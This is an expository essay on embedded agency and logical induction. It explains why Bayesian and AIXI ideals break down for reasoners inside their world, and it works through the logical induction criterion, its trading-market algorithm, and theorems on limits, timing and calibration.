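# Logical induction and infra-Bayesian physicalism as evidence for an exact theory of rationality

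## Why a reasoner inside its world lacks a standard of ideal reasoning

Logical induction (2016) and infra-Bayesian physicalism (2021) are mathematical theories about embedded agents, which are reasoners that are part of the world they reason about and smaller than it. People and computers are embedded agents. The textbook account of perfect reasoning describes a mind that looks at the world from outside and can hold a complete model of it. Both theories are attempts to define good reasoning for an agent without those advantages. They also bear on the older question of whether rationality has an exact theory. The AI researcher Richard Ngo coined the term "realism about rationality" for the view that a simple and powerful formal theory can capture reasoning and intelligence.

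### The standard ideal

The textbook account is Bayesian. A Bayesian reasoner holds a set of hypotheses about the world, gives each a probability, and revises those probabilities by Bayes' rule as evidence e comes in:

P(h | e) = P(e | h) · P(h) / P(e)

A hypothesis gains probability to the extent that it predicted what happened. Suppose a reasoner thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, and then sees it land heads three times in a row. That result has a probability of 1/8 if the coin is fair and 1 if it is two-headed, so the odds move from even to 8 to 1 in favour of the two-headed coin.

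The rule works as an ideal only under certain assumptions. The reasoner must know every logical consequence of its beliefs (logical omniscience), or it could not tell what each hypothesis predicts. Its hypotheses must include the true environment (realizability). The usual models of a Bayesian who also acts assume that agent and environment are separate and interact only through actions and observations. This is called the Cartesian framework, after Descartes' division of mind from matter.

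Philosophers who study ideal reasoning know that no human achieves it. *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, a defence of their work, lists logical omniscience, infinitely precise degrees of belief and instant updating among the ideal's norms. It argues that these norms are still worth having because any standard fitted to human limits depends on convention and on which limits one holds fixed. This is a fair defence when a reasoner merely falls short of the ideal. But when the reasoner is inside the world it reasons about, parts of the ideal contradict each other, so it is unclear what the reasoner is falling short of.

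The ideal's fullest form combines Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, from the 1960s, with Marcus Hutter's AIXI, from 2000. Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence of data by considering every computer program that could have produced it. A program ℓ bits long gets the weight 2^(−ℓ), which is the chance of writing it by tossing a coin for each bit, so a 10-bit program counts about a thousand times as much as a 20-bit one. Solomonoff induction discards programs that contradict the data and uses the remaining weights to calculate the probability of the next symbol. AIXI also chooses actions. It weights possible environments in the same way, considers the observations and rewards that might follow each sequence of actions, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can carry out either procedure exactly. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness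 Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe AIXI as an intended "formal gold standard" and as a "Cartesian dualist". They liken it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen, presses buttons and never supposes that the game is simulating the player.

### What breaks inside the world

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the 87,653rd digit of pi. Someone who has not computed the digit should presumably assign about a 10% probability to its being a 7. But this violates the laws of probability, which require B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. If the digit is in fact a 7, then "1+1=2" implies "the digit is a 7", because there is no possible case in which the first is true and the second is false. A coherent Bayesian must therefore be as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1+1=2. If the digit is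 not a 7, the same law requires the probability to be zero.

The uncertainty in this case is logical uncertainty, which concerns what follows from things already known. More thinking can remove it, whereas no amount of thinking reveals how an unseen coin landed. Ordinary probability theory deals only with the coin's kind of uncertainty. One fix, similar to one Ian Hacking suggested in 1967, is to exempt the reasoner from the law until it has proved the implication. But as Garrabrant and colleagues note, this leaves open the original question of what the probability should be before the reasoner finds a proof.

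More computing power would settle the digit but not the general problem. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, trace that problem to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that no computable assignment of probabilities agrees with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich mathematical theory. A reasoner cannot start from a flawed assignment and simply update on each theorem it proves, because its beliefs would swing back and forth without approaching sensible estimates. Logical uncertainty also weakens the classic argument for the probability laws, which is that anyone who breaks them is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. A bookmaker can make a Dutch book against anyone who does not know a logical fact that the bookmaker knows, so full immunity requires omniscience.

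An embedded reasoner has beliefs about itself, so there can be sentences to which it cannot consistently assign any fixed probability. Campbell-Moore (2015), in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, studies one such sentence, S: "The probability of this sentence is less than 1/2". If a reasoner that knows its own probabilities gives S a probability below 1/2, it can see that S is true and ought to give it 1. If it gives S a probability of 1/2 or more, it can see that S is false and ought to give it 0. A reasoner that can express S therefore cannot both obey the probability axioms and know its own probabilities, although each requirement seems harmless.

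Campbell-Moore argues against banning such sentences because they can arise by accident in ordinary speech. For example, Smith, a candidate for prime minister, might profess low confidence in anything the future prime minister says today, not knowing that Smith will win. Campbell-Moore instead gives some sentences a range of probabilities and restates the principle of self-knowledge using a notion of truth. Paul Christiano and colleagues kept single numbers but let the reasoner know its own probabilities only approximately. The paradox by itself does not favour either solution.

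Demski and Garrabrant give a version of the problem that doesn't rely on odd sentences. Someone has to map the final route of a road still under construction, and the builders will look at the map and then build a different route. A map can be accurate if what it describes stays fixed, but this map affects the route it is meant to describe. A reasoner's beliefs are in the same position whenever something in the world responds to them.

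A simpler obstacle is that the agent is smaller than its world. Suppose an agent has n bits of memory and its world consists of that memory and one further bit. The world has twice as many possible states as the memory, so the agent cannot represent each one separately. A fully detailed model of the world would also have to include the agent, the model in its memory, the model within that model, and so on. A short description might still fit, since a few equations and a starting state could in principle specify the whole universe, and the agent might even know them. But applying Bayes' rule requires knowing what each hypothesis predicts, and the agent cannot work out everything those equations imply, so it again faces logical uncertainty.

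If the truth is not among a Bayesian's hypotheses, there is still a bound on how much worse its predictions can be than those of any hypothesis it does hold. The bound is the logarithm of one over that hypothesis's starting probability. For a hypothesis that starts at one in a thousand, the Bayesian accumulates at most about ten bits more error than the hypothesis does, however long it runs. Demski and Garrabrant list what can go wrong despite this bound. The probabilities may oscillate forever, claims given 70% probability need not come true 70% of the time, and estimates of averages or hidden causes can be badly off. The bound also covers only predictions, and the optimality results they report for AIXI's actions all assume realizability, meaning that the truth is among the hypotheses.

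AIXI would face this problem even with unlimited memory. It considers a very wide class of environments, all those whose probabilities a computer can approximate from below, but AIXI itself lies outside that class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that when two AIXIs share a world, each faces an environment it does not consider, so theorems that assume it does consider its environment no longer apply.

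How much damage this does is partly an open question. Wyeth and Hutter studied a variant of AIXI that predicts its whole history, including its own actions, as if a single process had generated it. They proved that certain contrived action sequences prevent it from ever settling on a very simple rule, that each observation copies the preceding action. A standard rescaling of the probabilities fixes this for deterministic environments, and nobody knows whether the agent's own choices would ever produce the bad sequences. Wyeth and Hutter consider a version built on reflective oracles more promising. These are hypothetical devices that answer questions about machines equipped with the same device, and answer at random where any definite answer would be paradoxical. An AIXI with such an oracle can include worlds containing agents as powerful as itself among its hypotheses, but it still needs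 unlimited computation.

That is not automatically a fault in an ideal. Demski and Garrabrant compare the complaint to a programmer telling a theorist that nobody would ever run the theorist's model, when the theorist only wanted to understand something. Their more specific objection is that AIXI explains good reasoning by making the agent much bigger than its world, while the puzzles of embedded agency are about what an agent should do when it is smaller than its world.

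Even a complete description of the world would not specify which part of it is the agent. Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, imagines two gods who know every true proposition about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, and neither knows which of the two he is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) compares this ignorance to being able to draw a map but not place the "you are here" arrow on it. Perception often helps. Lewis allows that an amnesiac lost in a library can work out who and where he is if he learns that only one person in the world has exactly his present view. Two copies of a program that receive identical inputs cannot use those inputs to work out which copy they are.

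Physics leaves the same gap, because its laws describe fields and particles without singling out an observer. An agent with a camera also needs to know which particles make up the camera and how their states correspond to the pixels it receives. These additions are called "bridge rules" in work on infra-Bayesian physicalism. In the Cartesian framework, a hypothesis has to predict the agent's own observations, so it must contain bridge rules as well as the laws of physics, which makes it more complex.

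### Criteria, algorithms and existence proofs

A replacement for the old ideal would be a rationality criterion, a mathematical condition that a reasoner's beliefs or choices either meet or fail, stated separately from any algorithm that meets it. For example, a list of numbers is in ascending order when no number is larger than the one after it. This criterion defines the order without specifying how to sort a list. Many algorithms produce lists that meet it, and the slowness of some is no objection to the definition. Logical induction likewise consists of a criterion and a separate algorithm whose probabilities satisfy it. The criterion is, roughly, that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits at the reasoner's expense while risking only a limited sum.

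An existence proof shows that something meets a stated condition, whether or not it is practical. Such proofs matter in this field because reasonable demands have repeatedly turned out to exclude one another. Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen properties that writers, some from before the mid-twentieth century, had wanted from a reasoner under logical uncertainty. Three of them cannot hold together: that a computer can calculate the probabilities or at least approach them, that the probabilities become logically consistent in the limit, and that the reasoner approaches certainty in a true general claim as it checks more instances. Their algorithm achieves the first two, along with ten others on the list, but not the third.

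Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, found a similar clash between the philosopher Hilary Putnam's demands that a logic of induction have a language rich enough for science, which means at least arithmetic, and that its probabilities be accessible, ideally computable. Suppose that such a system gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic and to no falsehood. If a formula of arithmetic could define those probabilities, another formula could pick out exactly the sentences with probability 1 and so define arithmetical truth, which Alfred Tarski proved no formula of arithmetic can do. Mercier and colleagues then weakened the system so that it tracks what is provable instead of what is true. The most natural weakening makes the probabilities definable, but still not computable. Logical induction avoids this obstacle by computing a sequence of improving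 guesses and requiring consistency only of their limit.

An existence proof therefore rules out a hidden contradiction, which matters a good deal here. Whether it also supports an exact theory of rationality depends on four questions.

1. Can anything meet the criterion? An existence proof answers yes, but only for the kind of reasoner it assumes. A proof about agents with unlimited computation leaves the matter open for agents without it.
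2. Is it the only natural criterion? If several equally reasonable conditions disagree, a proof that one of them is satisfiable may tell us more about a choice its inventors made than about rationality. The two ways out of the paradox about S raise exactly this suspicion.
3. Does it say anything at finite times? A condition on an infinite sequence can permit any behaviour at all over the first million steps. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that one can take a reasoner that meets their criterion, set all its probabilities to zero on the 23rd day, and have a reasoner that still meets it.
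4. Can more be built on it? Bayesian probability earned its standing partly through what people made with it, including a theory of decision and a large part of statistics. A criterion for beliefs might pass every other test and still give no guidance on how to act, or on how to design a reasoner that anyone could run.

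## The logical induction criterion and the algorithm that meets it, 2016

Garrabrant and colleagues wrote *Logical Induction* at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, California. They wanted a rationality criterion for a reasoner whose beliefs change because it has thought for longer. In slides on the work, they use the example of the claim that the tenth digit of the square root of 10 is a 7. A sensible reasoner might give this claim a probability of 10% after a minute, 1% after a day and 0% in the end. Bayes' rule doesn't cover these changes, because no new evidence has come in.

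### What earlier proposals asked for

I. J. Good pointed out in 1950 that only a logically omniscient reasoner can fully obey the laws of probability, and he suggested a weaker kind of consistency for other reasoners. Hacking suggested another in 1967, together with a weaker form of the Dutch book test. In 1964, Haim Gaifman instead formalized the beliefs that a reasoner ought to reach if it could think forever. These beliefs should be coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability and give every theorem a probability of 1.

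Beliefs should be coherent once inquiry is finished, but it is wrong to require coherence while inquiry is still under way. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, explains why with a theorem he credits to Gaifman. A coherent set of beliefs amounts to a probability distribution over all the mathematical structures in which the axioms hold. Every provable sentence is true in all of those structures, so it gets probability 1 immediately, even if no one has found a proof.

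A requirement to give the right answers only in the limit is too easy to meet. A program can give every sentence a probability of 0, search for proofs, and change a sentence's probability to 1 when it finds a proof of it. In the limit, it gives probability 1 to exactly the provable sentences, but it never gives a useful probability to a sentence it hasn't proved. Abram Demski's 2012 procedure did better, since a computer can run it and its probabilities become fully coherent in the limit. Demski also required positive probability for every consistent theory whose axioms a computer can list.

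Some of these wishes conflict. In 2013, Marcus Hutter and colleagues proposed a set of probabilities that had many of the desired properties, including Gaifman's demand that certainty in a general claim grow as confirmed instances accumulate. Will Sawin and Demski then proved that no computer can even approximate these probabilities, or any others that meet Gaifman's demand, satisfy a very weak form of coherence, and avoid extreme values where there is no proof. The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues does not meet Gaifman's demand. It also fails the practical demands that it run efficiently and direct its computation towards questions that matter for a decision. They designed it to be computable and hard to exploit, and its other ten properties follow from those two.

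### Markets, shares and traders

The theory divides time into days. A **deductive process** is a computer program that outputs a finite set of sentences Dₙ by day n, and each set includes the one before it. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. One could also picture mathematicians adding machine-checked proofs to an official database.

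A **market** is a computable sequence of price lists P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. Pₙ(φ) is the price of the sentence φ on day n, a fraction between 0 and 1, and it is also the reasoner's probability for φ. The reasoner has to write out its beliefs because the theory separates what the reasoner already believes from what it could work out. For example, most people know at once that 1+1+1+1 is even, but they would have to count if there were fifteen or twenty ones.

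A **share** in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner must buy and sell shares at its own prices. If its price for φ is 0.70, anyone can buy a share from it for 70 cents. Anyone can also sell it a share without owning one, which means taking 70 cents now and owing $1 if φ is true.

A **trading strategy** for day n is a formula that turns the prices through that day into an order. For example, the order 3φ − 2ψ means buying three shares in φ and selling two in ψ. At prices of 40 and 30 cents, it costs 3 × 0.40 − 2 × 0.30 = $0.60, so the trade is recorded in full as −0.60 + 3φ − 2ψ. The quantities must be continuous functions of the prices, so a tiny change in a price cannot change the order abruptly.

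One strategy that Garrabrant and colleagues describe compares the price of φ with the price of "not not φ", which must have the same truth value. If φ is cheaper by δ, the strategy buys δ shares in φ and sells δ shares in "not not φ". It profits from the inconsistency and contains no information about what φ means. In Solomonoff induction, by contrast, each program must predict the whole stream of data.

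A **trader** is a sequence of strategies, one for each day. It is **efficiently computable** if a program can write out the strategy for day n in a number of steps that grows no faster than a polynomial in n, such as n² or n⁵. The computing time can increase each day, but it cannot keep doubling every day.

### Plausible worlds and exploitation

A trader may hold shares for years before anyone knows what they are worth, so the theory defines their value relative to **worlds**, each of which labels every sentence true or false. A world is plausible on day n if it makes every sentence in Dₙ true and follows the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A world in which the same digit of pi is both a 7 and a 3 therefore remains plausible until the deductive process outputs sentences that exclude it by those rules alone. The definition requires only these rules because a computer can check them for any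 finite set of sentences but cannot check full logical consistency.

After day n, a trader's cash and shares have some value in each plausible world. Collect those values over all days:

{ W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ) : n = 1, 2, 3, …, and W is a world plausible on day n }

Here Tᵢ is the trade made on day i, including the cash paid or received, and W(…) is its value in the world W. The trader **exploits** the market if this collection has a lower bound but no upper bound, meaning that the trader's possible losses never exceed some fixed sum while its possible gains grow without limit.

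The **logical induction criterion** is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. A market that meets this criterion is called a logical inductor over the given deductive process.

### An exploited market, day by day

Suppose A is the sentence "this program outputs 0 on input 7" and B is "this program outputs 1 on input 7". The program takes a long time to run, so neither sentence is settled yet. They cannot both be true, but the market prices each at 0.70 every day. The deductive process outputs "not both A and B" on day 3. A trader sells one share in each sentence every day, for a total of $1.40 a day.

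| Day | Cash received so far | Shares sold so far | Worst plausible world | Value in that world | Value if neither is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.40 | 1 of A, 1 of B | both true | −$0.60 | $1.40 |
| 2 | $2.80 | 2 of A, 2 of B | both true | −$1.20 | $2.80 |
| 3 | $4.20 | 3 of A, 3 of B | one true | $1.20 | $4.20 |
| 4 | $5.60 | 4 of A, 4 of B | one true | $1.60 | $5.60 |
| 10 | $14.00 | 10 of A, 10 of B | one true | $4.00 | $14.00 |
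| 100 | $140.00 | 100 of A, 100 of B | one true | $40.00 | $140.00 |

On the first two days, a world where both sentences are true is still plausible, and the trader would owe $2 in that world for every $1.40 it has received. From day 3 onwards, it can owe at most $1 for every $1.40. Its value therefore never falls below −$1.20 in any plausible world and rises by at least 40 cents a day from day 3, so it exploits the market whichever sentence is true. If the program finishes on day 200 and outputs 0, the trader has received $280, owes $200 and is $80 ahead.

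If each sentence sold for 45 cents instead, the same sales would bring in 90 cents a day, and the trader might owe $1. It would lose 10 cents a day in any world where one of the sentences is true. As long as such a world stayed plausible, the trader's possible losses would grow without limit, so it would not exploit the market.

A more careful trader would wait until day 3 and then sell P(A) + P(B) − 1 shares in each sentence, or none if that number is negative. If both prices are 0.70, it sells 0.4 of a share in each, receives 56 cents and owes at most 40 cents. As the sum of the two prices falls to 1, the number of shares it sells shrinks smoothly to zero.

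This trader starts on day 3 because that number is written into its program, and it has no way to compute in advance that day 3 is the right day. The criterion covers every efficient trader, including those that contain the right number by luck, so a market can fail it even if nobody could have identified the profitable trader beforehand. Garrabrant and colleagues use traders of this kind to prove that a logical inductor's prices obey the laws of probability in the limit.

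The criterion is much less strict about errors that eventually stop. If the market corrected its prices after day 1,000, the careful trader would gain less than $560 in any world, and a market can lose any finite amount to a trader and still be a logical inductor.

### The Dutch book argument, weakened and strengthened

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used the classical Dutch book argument in the 1930s to support the laws of probability. Their bookmaker would need only one round against the market above. The bookmaker sells the reasoner one share in A and one in B for $1.40 and pays back at most $1, so the reasoner is sure to lose at least 40 cents. The classical standard therefore counts the reasoner as irrational on day 1, even though nobody has yet proved that A and B exclude each other.

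In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter account of the theory, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) present their criterion as a weaker form of the classical Dutch book test. It considers only efficient traders rather than every possible bookmaker. A reasoner fails only if such a trader can gain without limit while taking limited risk, so a single sure loss is not enough. The criterion also counts every world that the deductive process has not yet excluded, rather than only the logically possible ones, which gives the reasoner time to discover what its beliefs imply.

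The criterion is stricter than the Dutch book argument in one respect, though. A Dutch book must make money in every case, but a trader can exploit a market by making unlimited gains in some plausible worlds while its losses in the others stay limited. Suppose the deductive process never refutes a certain sentence, but the sentence's price sinks towards zero. A trader can buy one share at 50 cents or less, another at 25 cents or less, another at 12.5, and so on, and it will spend no more than $1 in total however many shares it buys. Even if the sentence is unprovable and the shares never pay out, the trader exploits the market, because worlds in which the sentence is true stay plausible and the value of its shares in those worlds grows without limit. A logical inductor therefore cannot become certain that a sentence is false if the deductive process never refutes it. The classical argument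 does allow someone to give a possible event a probability of zero, because doing so does not guarantee a loss.

The restriction to polynomial time is partly a matter of convenience. Garrabrant and colleagues chose it because polynomial-time programs are easy to combine in proofs, and they say that a stricter limit would give "dumber" inductors that run faster. Each class of traders gives a different criterion, which matters for realism about rationality because the theory does not single out one standard for all reasoners. The definition of exploitation and the method of proving that an inductor exists are the same for every criterion in this family. These shared elements are the exact part of the theory, and whoever applies it has to choose how capable the traders should be.

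### Finding prices that defeat one trader

Garrabrant and colleagues prove their main theorem, that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process, by constructing one. The construction is difficult because there are infinitely many traders, and each trader's order depends on the prices the algorithm has to set.

It helps to begin with one trader and one sentence. Suppose the trader buys 0.6 − p shares when the price is p, and sells when that number is negative. At a price of 0.6 it does nothing, so it gains nothing. With several sentences, changing one price may change the orders for all the others. The proof deals with this by means of a rule for adjusting prices:

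new price of φ = old price of φ + number of shares in φ that the trader would buy

If the result is below 0 or above 1, the rule replaces it with 0 or 1. Adding shares to prices makes no economic sense, but it works for the proof. When there are k sentences, the possible price lists form a k-dimensional cube, and the rule maps each point in the cube to a point in the same cube. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that any continuous map of this kind leaves at least one point unchanged. At that point, any sentence the trader buys must cost $1 and any sentence it sells must cost $0, so neither trade can make a profit in any world.

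The argument fails if a trader's orders can jump as the price changes. Suppose a trader buys one share when the price is below 0.60 and sells one otherwise. At 0.59 it buys and gains 41 cents if the sentence is true, while at 0.60 it sells and gains 60 cents if the sentence is false, so no price rules out a gain. In a reply to Yuan, Oscar Cunningham explains that a permitted strategy would have to shift gradually from buying to selling over a small interval around 0.60.

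Jumps cause even more trouble with a sentence like Campbell-Moore's S, which in a market is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If the price is 49 cents, S is true and a buyer gains 51 cents, while if the price is 50 cents, S is false and a seller gains 50 cents. A trader that could switch abruptly between buying and selling would therefore profit at any price. Continuity prevents this by making the trader insensitive to very small differences in price. It also allows a logical inductor to hold sensible beliefs about its own probabilities.

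Brouwer's theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist but doesn't give a way to calculate them, and the prices may not be fractions. The algorithm therefore searches through all finite lists of fractional prices until it finds one at which the order for day n can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world. Continuity ensures that such a list exists near the fixed point. Over all days, the trader gains at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar, so the trader does not exploit the market.

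### From one trader to all of them

The algorithm handles every trader at once by combining them into a single large trader, which Garrabrant and colleagues call the trading firm. If the traders were simply added together, one trader's unlimited losses could cancel another's unlimited gains. For instance, a trader might buy 10 shares when a price dips and sell them when it recovers, then do the same with 100 shares, then 1,000. It profits each time, but the amount it has at risk before each sale keeps growing.

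The algorithm gives each trader a budget of b dollars. Each day it works out how much of the budget is left in every plausible world and scales the trader's order down if the order could overspend in any of them. If the trader's original orders would have used up the whole budget on an earlier day, the trader stops trading for good.

With a budget of $2, the trader in the table trades exactly as before, because it never risks more than $1.20. With a budget of $1, it has 40 cents left after day 1 in the world where both sentences are true. Its order for day 2 could lose 60 cents there, so the algorithm cuts the order to two-thirds of its size. By day 3 the original orders would have lost $1.20, so this version trades nothing from then on and misses the profitable period. The firm therefore includes a copy of every trader with each budget of $1, $2, $3 and so on. Any trader that exploits the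 market has some limit to its possible losses, so at least one copy has a budget large enough that the algorithm never cuts its orders.

The algorithm lists all the efficient traders by going through every pair of a program and a polynomial. For each pair, it runs the program for the number of steps the polynomial allows and uses the output if it is a valid strategy. Otherwise, that trader does nothing that day. Trader number k joins on day k, and its version with budget b has a weight of 2^(−k−b) in the firm's order. The weighted budgets add up to $2, so the firm can never lose more than that.

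If trader k exploits the market with a budget of b dollars, the firm's value is always at least 2^(−k−b) times that trader's value, minus $2. For the tenth trader on the list with a budget of $2, the weight is 1/4,096, so when the trader has gained $1 million, the firm has gained at least $242. If any one trader's gains are unlimited, the firm's gains are therefore unlimited too.

The complete algorithm does the following on day n:

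1. It computes the firm's strategy from the past prices, the deductive process and the first n traders.
2. It searches for prices at which that strategy can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world.
3. It adopts those prices as the reasoner's probabilities for the day.

If any efficient trader exploited these prices, the firm would too. But the firm can never gain more than $1, so no efficient trader exploits them.

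The algorithm learns mathematics through the traders' budgets, the only place where proved sentences directly enter the calculation. The search for prices covers every world, even those that contradict proved theorems. In the example, a trader who buys A and B for $1.40 always risks losing everything in the world where neither is true, so its budget runs down. Once "not both" appears, a trader who sells the pair at that price risks nothing and can continue indefinitely. The firm's order then shifts towards selling, and the algorithm has to lower the prices to balance it.

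The algorithm has no built-in knowledge of arithmetic. The deductive process could replace each basic sentence with a number and report only that #8517 is false, or that #92305 or #19666 is true, and the algorithm would still develop accurate beliefs about arithmetic. But the algorithm is harder to understand than the criterion, because it is hard to follow how it arrives at any particular belief. Garrabrant and colleagues concede that the updating mechanism is "not very transparent" and that there may be a more principled account of how a single inference should change a probability.

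### Running time and practicality

*Logical Induction* gives no running time for the algorithm. The time depends on the sequence in which the algorithm lists the traders and the fractions, and Garrabrant and colleagues leave both sequences open because they wanted clear proofs more than speed. The method in their proof is very slow. To test one list of prices, it checks the firm's order against every combination of truth values for the sentences involved. For 100 sentences there are about 10^30 combinations, and the search may have to test very many lists each day.

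Cunningham notes in the same reply to Yuan that the trading firm is not itself an efficient trader. A reasoner that uses this algorithm does far more computation than any of the traders it is protected from. The result therefore proves that a computer can meet the criterion if it has no limit on the time it spends each day, which is more than Solomonoff induction or AIXI can offer. The result does not prove that a reasoner with the resources of an actual embedded agent could meet it.

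Another limit applies to every logical inductor over a theory that can describe computer programs. The price of any provable sentence approaches $1, but no program can calculate a deadline by which it will come within a given distance of $1. If such a program existed, one could test whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof while also watching for a price that was still too low after its deadline. One of the two searches would always succeed, because the price of an unprovable sentence settles below $1. But no general test for provability exists.

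Garrabrant and colleagues called their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They compared it to Solomonoff induction, which nobody can run. Its basic method of consulting many predictors, rewarding accuracy and penalizing complexity is nonetheless common in statistics and machine learning, and they hoped logical induction would prove useful in the same indirect way. They suggested an experiment that would take a narrow field of reasoning, use only very fast traders, and find roughly stable prices with standard approximation methods. They had not tried it, and left open whether the program would learn logical patterns well.

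## What logical inductors prove about their own beliefs

Garrabrant and colleagues prove about fifty theorems that apply to every logical inductor, not only to the slow algorithm they built. In most of the proofs, they suppose that a market lacks some good property, describe a trader who could profit from this without limit, and conclude that the market is not a logical inductor. Some theorems describe only the limits that a market's prices approach over infinitely many days. Others concern its price on day n for the nth sentence in a list, when a proof of that sentence may not be found until much later.

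### Prices in the limit

The price Pₙ(φ) of every sentence φ converges to a limit P∞(φ). Suppose a price swung between 40 and 60 cents forever. A trader could buy one share whenever the price fell to 40 cents and sell it whenever the price rose to 60, making 20 cents each time. The trader would never own more than one share, so it would never risk more than 40 cents, and its profits would grow without limit.

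The limiting prices are also coherent. By a theorem of Gaifman's, this follows if provable sentences end up at $1, refutable sentences end up at $0, and the price of "φ or ψ" is the sum of the prices of φ and ψ whenever the two exclude each other. If any of these conditions failed, a trader could wait until the deductive process had output the relevant fact and the prices had almost settled, then make the same profitable trade every day. For example, if two such sentences φ and ψ settle at 30 cents each and "φ or ψ" settles at 50 cents, the trader can buy a share in "φ or ψ", sell one share in each of the others and keep 10 cents, because the payouts on the shares it bought and sold always cancel out.

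P∞ is therefore a probability distribution over all consistent ways of answering the questions the axioms leave open, and it stays uncertain about each question. In their shorter account, Garrabrant and colleagues value this uncertainty because a reasoner can later learn an answer and update on it without trouble.

The most ambitious theorem about the limit compares P∞ with Solomonoff induction. Suppose the language contains symbols b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on, about which the axioms are silent. They might stand for the bits of a webcam feed. Let P∞(σ) be the limiting probability that these bits begin with the string σ, and let M(σ) be the probability that Solomonoff's method gives to the same string. Then there is a constant C greater than zero such that, for every string σ,

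P∞(σ) ≥ C · M(σ)

If C were 1/1,000, the limiting beliefs would accumulate at most about ten bits more error than Solomonoff induction, however long the sequence.

The trader in this proof calculates better and better lower estimates of M(σ) and buys shares in strings priced far below those estimates, spending at most $1 in total. If no constant C worked, traders of this kind could buy shares whose average payout, weighted by M, was arbitrarily large. At least one sequence of bits must pay as much as the average, and that sequence stays plausible because the axioms don't constrain the bits.

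The comparison doesn't hold in reverse, because P∞ gives a positive probability to the set of sequences that encode complete, consistent extensions of Peano arithmetic, while Solomonoff's method gives that set zero. But both are ideals: no computer can calculate P∞ exactly, and the market's prices on a given day may be far from it.

### Patterns learned on time

Demski's 2012 procedure already had coherent probabilities in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues mainly add results about timing. Their definition covers lists of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on that an efficient program can write out. A market assigns the probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on to these sentences "in a timely manner" if the gap between Pₙ(φₙ) and pₙ shrinks to zero as n grows. The definition sets no limit on how long the gap can take to shrink, which became a main complaint against the theory.

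The choice to check sentence n on day n makes little difference. The even-numbered sentences form an efficient list, and so do the odd-numbered ones, so the market must eventually keep up with two sentences a day. The same argument works for any polynomial rate.

**Provability induction** is the basic theorem of this kind. If every sentence in the list is provable, Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 1, and if every sentence is refutable, it approaches 0. For example, a very slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although the axioms cannot prove this for all inputs at once. Running the program on any single input gives a proof for that input, but this could take billions of years, while writing down the sentence "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" takes almost no time. A logical inductor eventually gives the nth such sentence a high probability by day n, and its lead over the deductive process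 can grow without limit.

To see why, suppose Pₙ(φₙ) fell below 95 cents infinitely often. A trader could buy one share at that price, wait for the proof, and then look for the next sentence priced that low. The criterion includes no penalty for waiting, however long the proof takes. The trader makes at least 5 cents each time and never has more than one share outstanding. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy checking Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims. After enough of them turned out to be right, Hardy could reasonably believe the next one before finding a proof.

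Believing lists of theorems is harder when a program must also disbelieve lists of refutable sentences and respect the relations between lists. Without those requirements, a program could succeed by believing everything. If exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, the probabilities a logical inductor assigns to the seven eventually add up to about 3, even while nobody can tell which three are true.

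Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the theory's inventors, discussed a looser kind of relation in the comments on Yuan's article. If two lists of hard-to-decide sentences can be paired so that the two sentences in each pair are usually both true or both false, a logical inductor's prices for one list will track its prices for the other, except where it has found a more accurate way to price them. The mathematician Mike Shulman replied that few of the analogies mathematicians use would come as paired lists. The theorem covers whatever an efficient program can spell out, which may leave out much of what people mean by a hunch.

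The digits of pi need a different theorem, because no efficient program can list the true claims about them. For example, the nth claim might be that a certain digit of pi is a 7, where the digit's position grows so fast with n that nobody could compute the digit by day n. Garrabrant and colleagues call a list of decidable sentences pseudorandom with frequency p if every efficient method of selecting infinitely many of them, including methods that use the market's own prices, selects sentences of which a fraction p are true in the long run. For such a list, Pₙ(φₙ), the market's price for the nth sentence on day n, approaches p.

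If the price of "this digit is a 7" fell below 8 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy on those days. Choosing the days when the price is below 8 cents is itself an efficient method of selecting digits (after some smoothing), so a tenth of the shares pay $1, and the trader gains at least 2 cents a share on average. The 10-cent price is temporary, since the price of each claim goes to $0 or $1 once the deductive process has worked out the digit.

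The application to pi requires assuming that its distant digits are this unpredictable. Yuan noted in 2016 that even the normality of pi, which implies that each digit appears a tenth of the time, was a wide-open problem.

Calibration is harder to guarantee. Imagine blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 sentences and so on, where all the sentences in a block are true if one distant digit of pi is even and false if it is odd. A reasoner who cannot predict the digits should give each sentence 50%. But after a block of a billion true sentences, most of the sentences it gave 50% will have been true, and a bigger block of false ones may then make most of them false. The general theorem therefore guarantees only that, among the sentences a market prices at about 80%, the proportion that are true keeps returning to about 80%, and that if this proportion converges, it converges to about 80%. A stronger theorem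 applies when the market can learn each answer before it has to make the next prediction.

### Beliefs about its own prices

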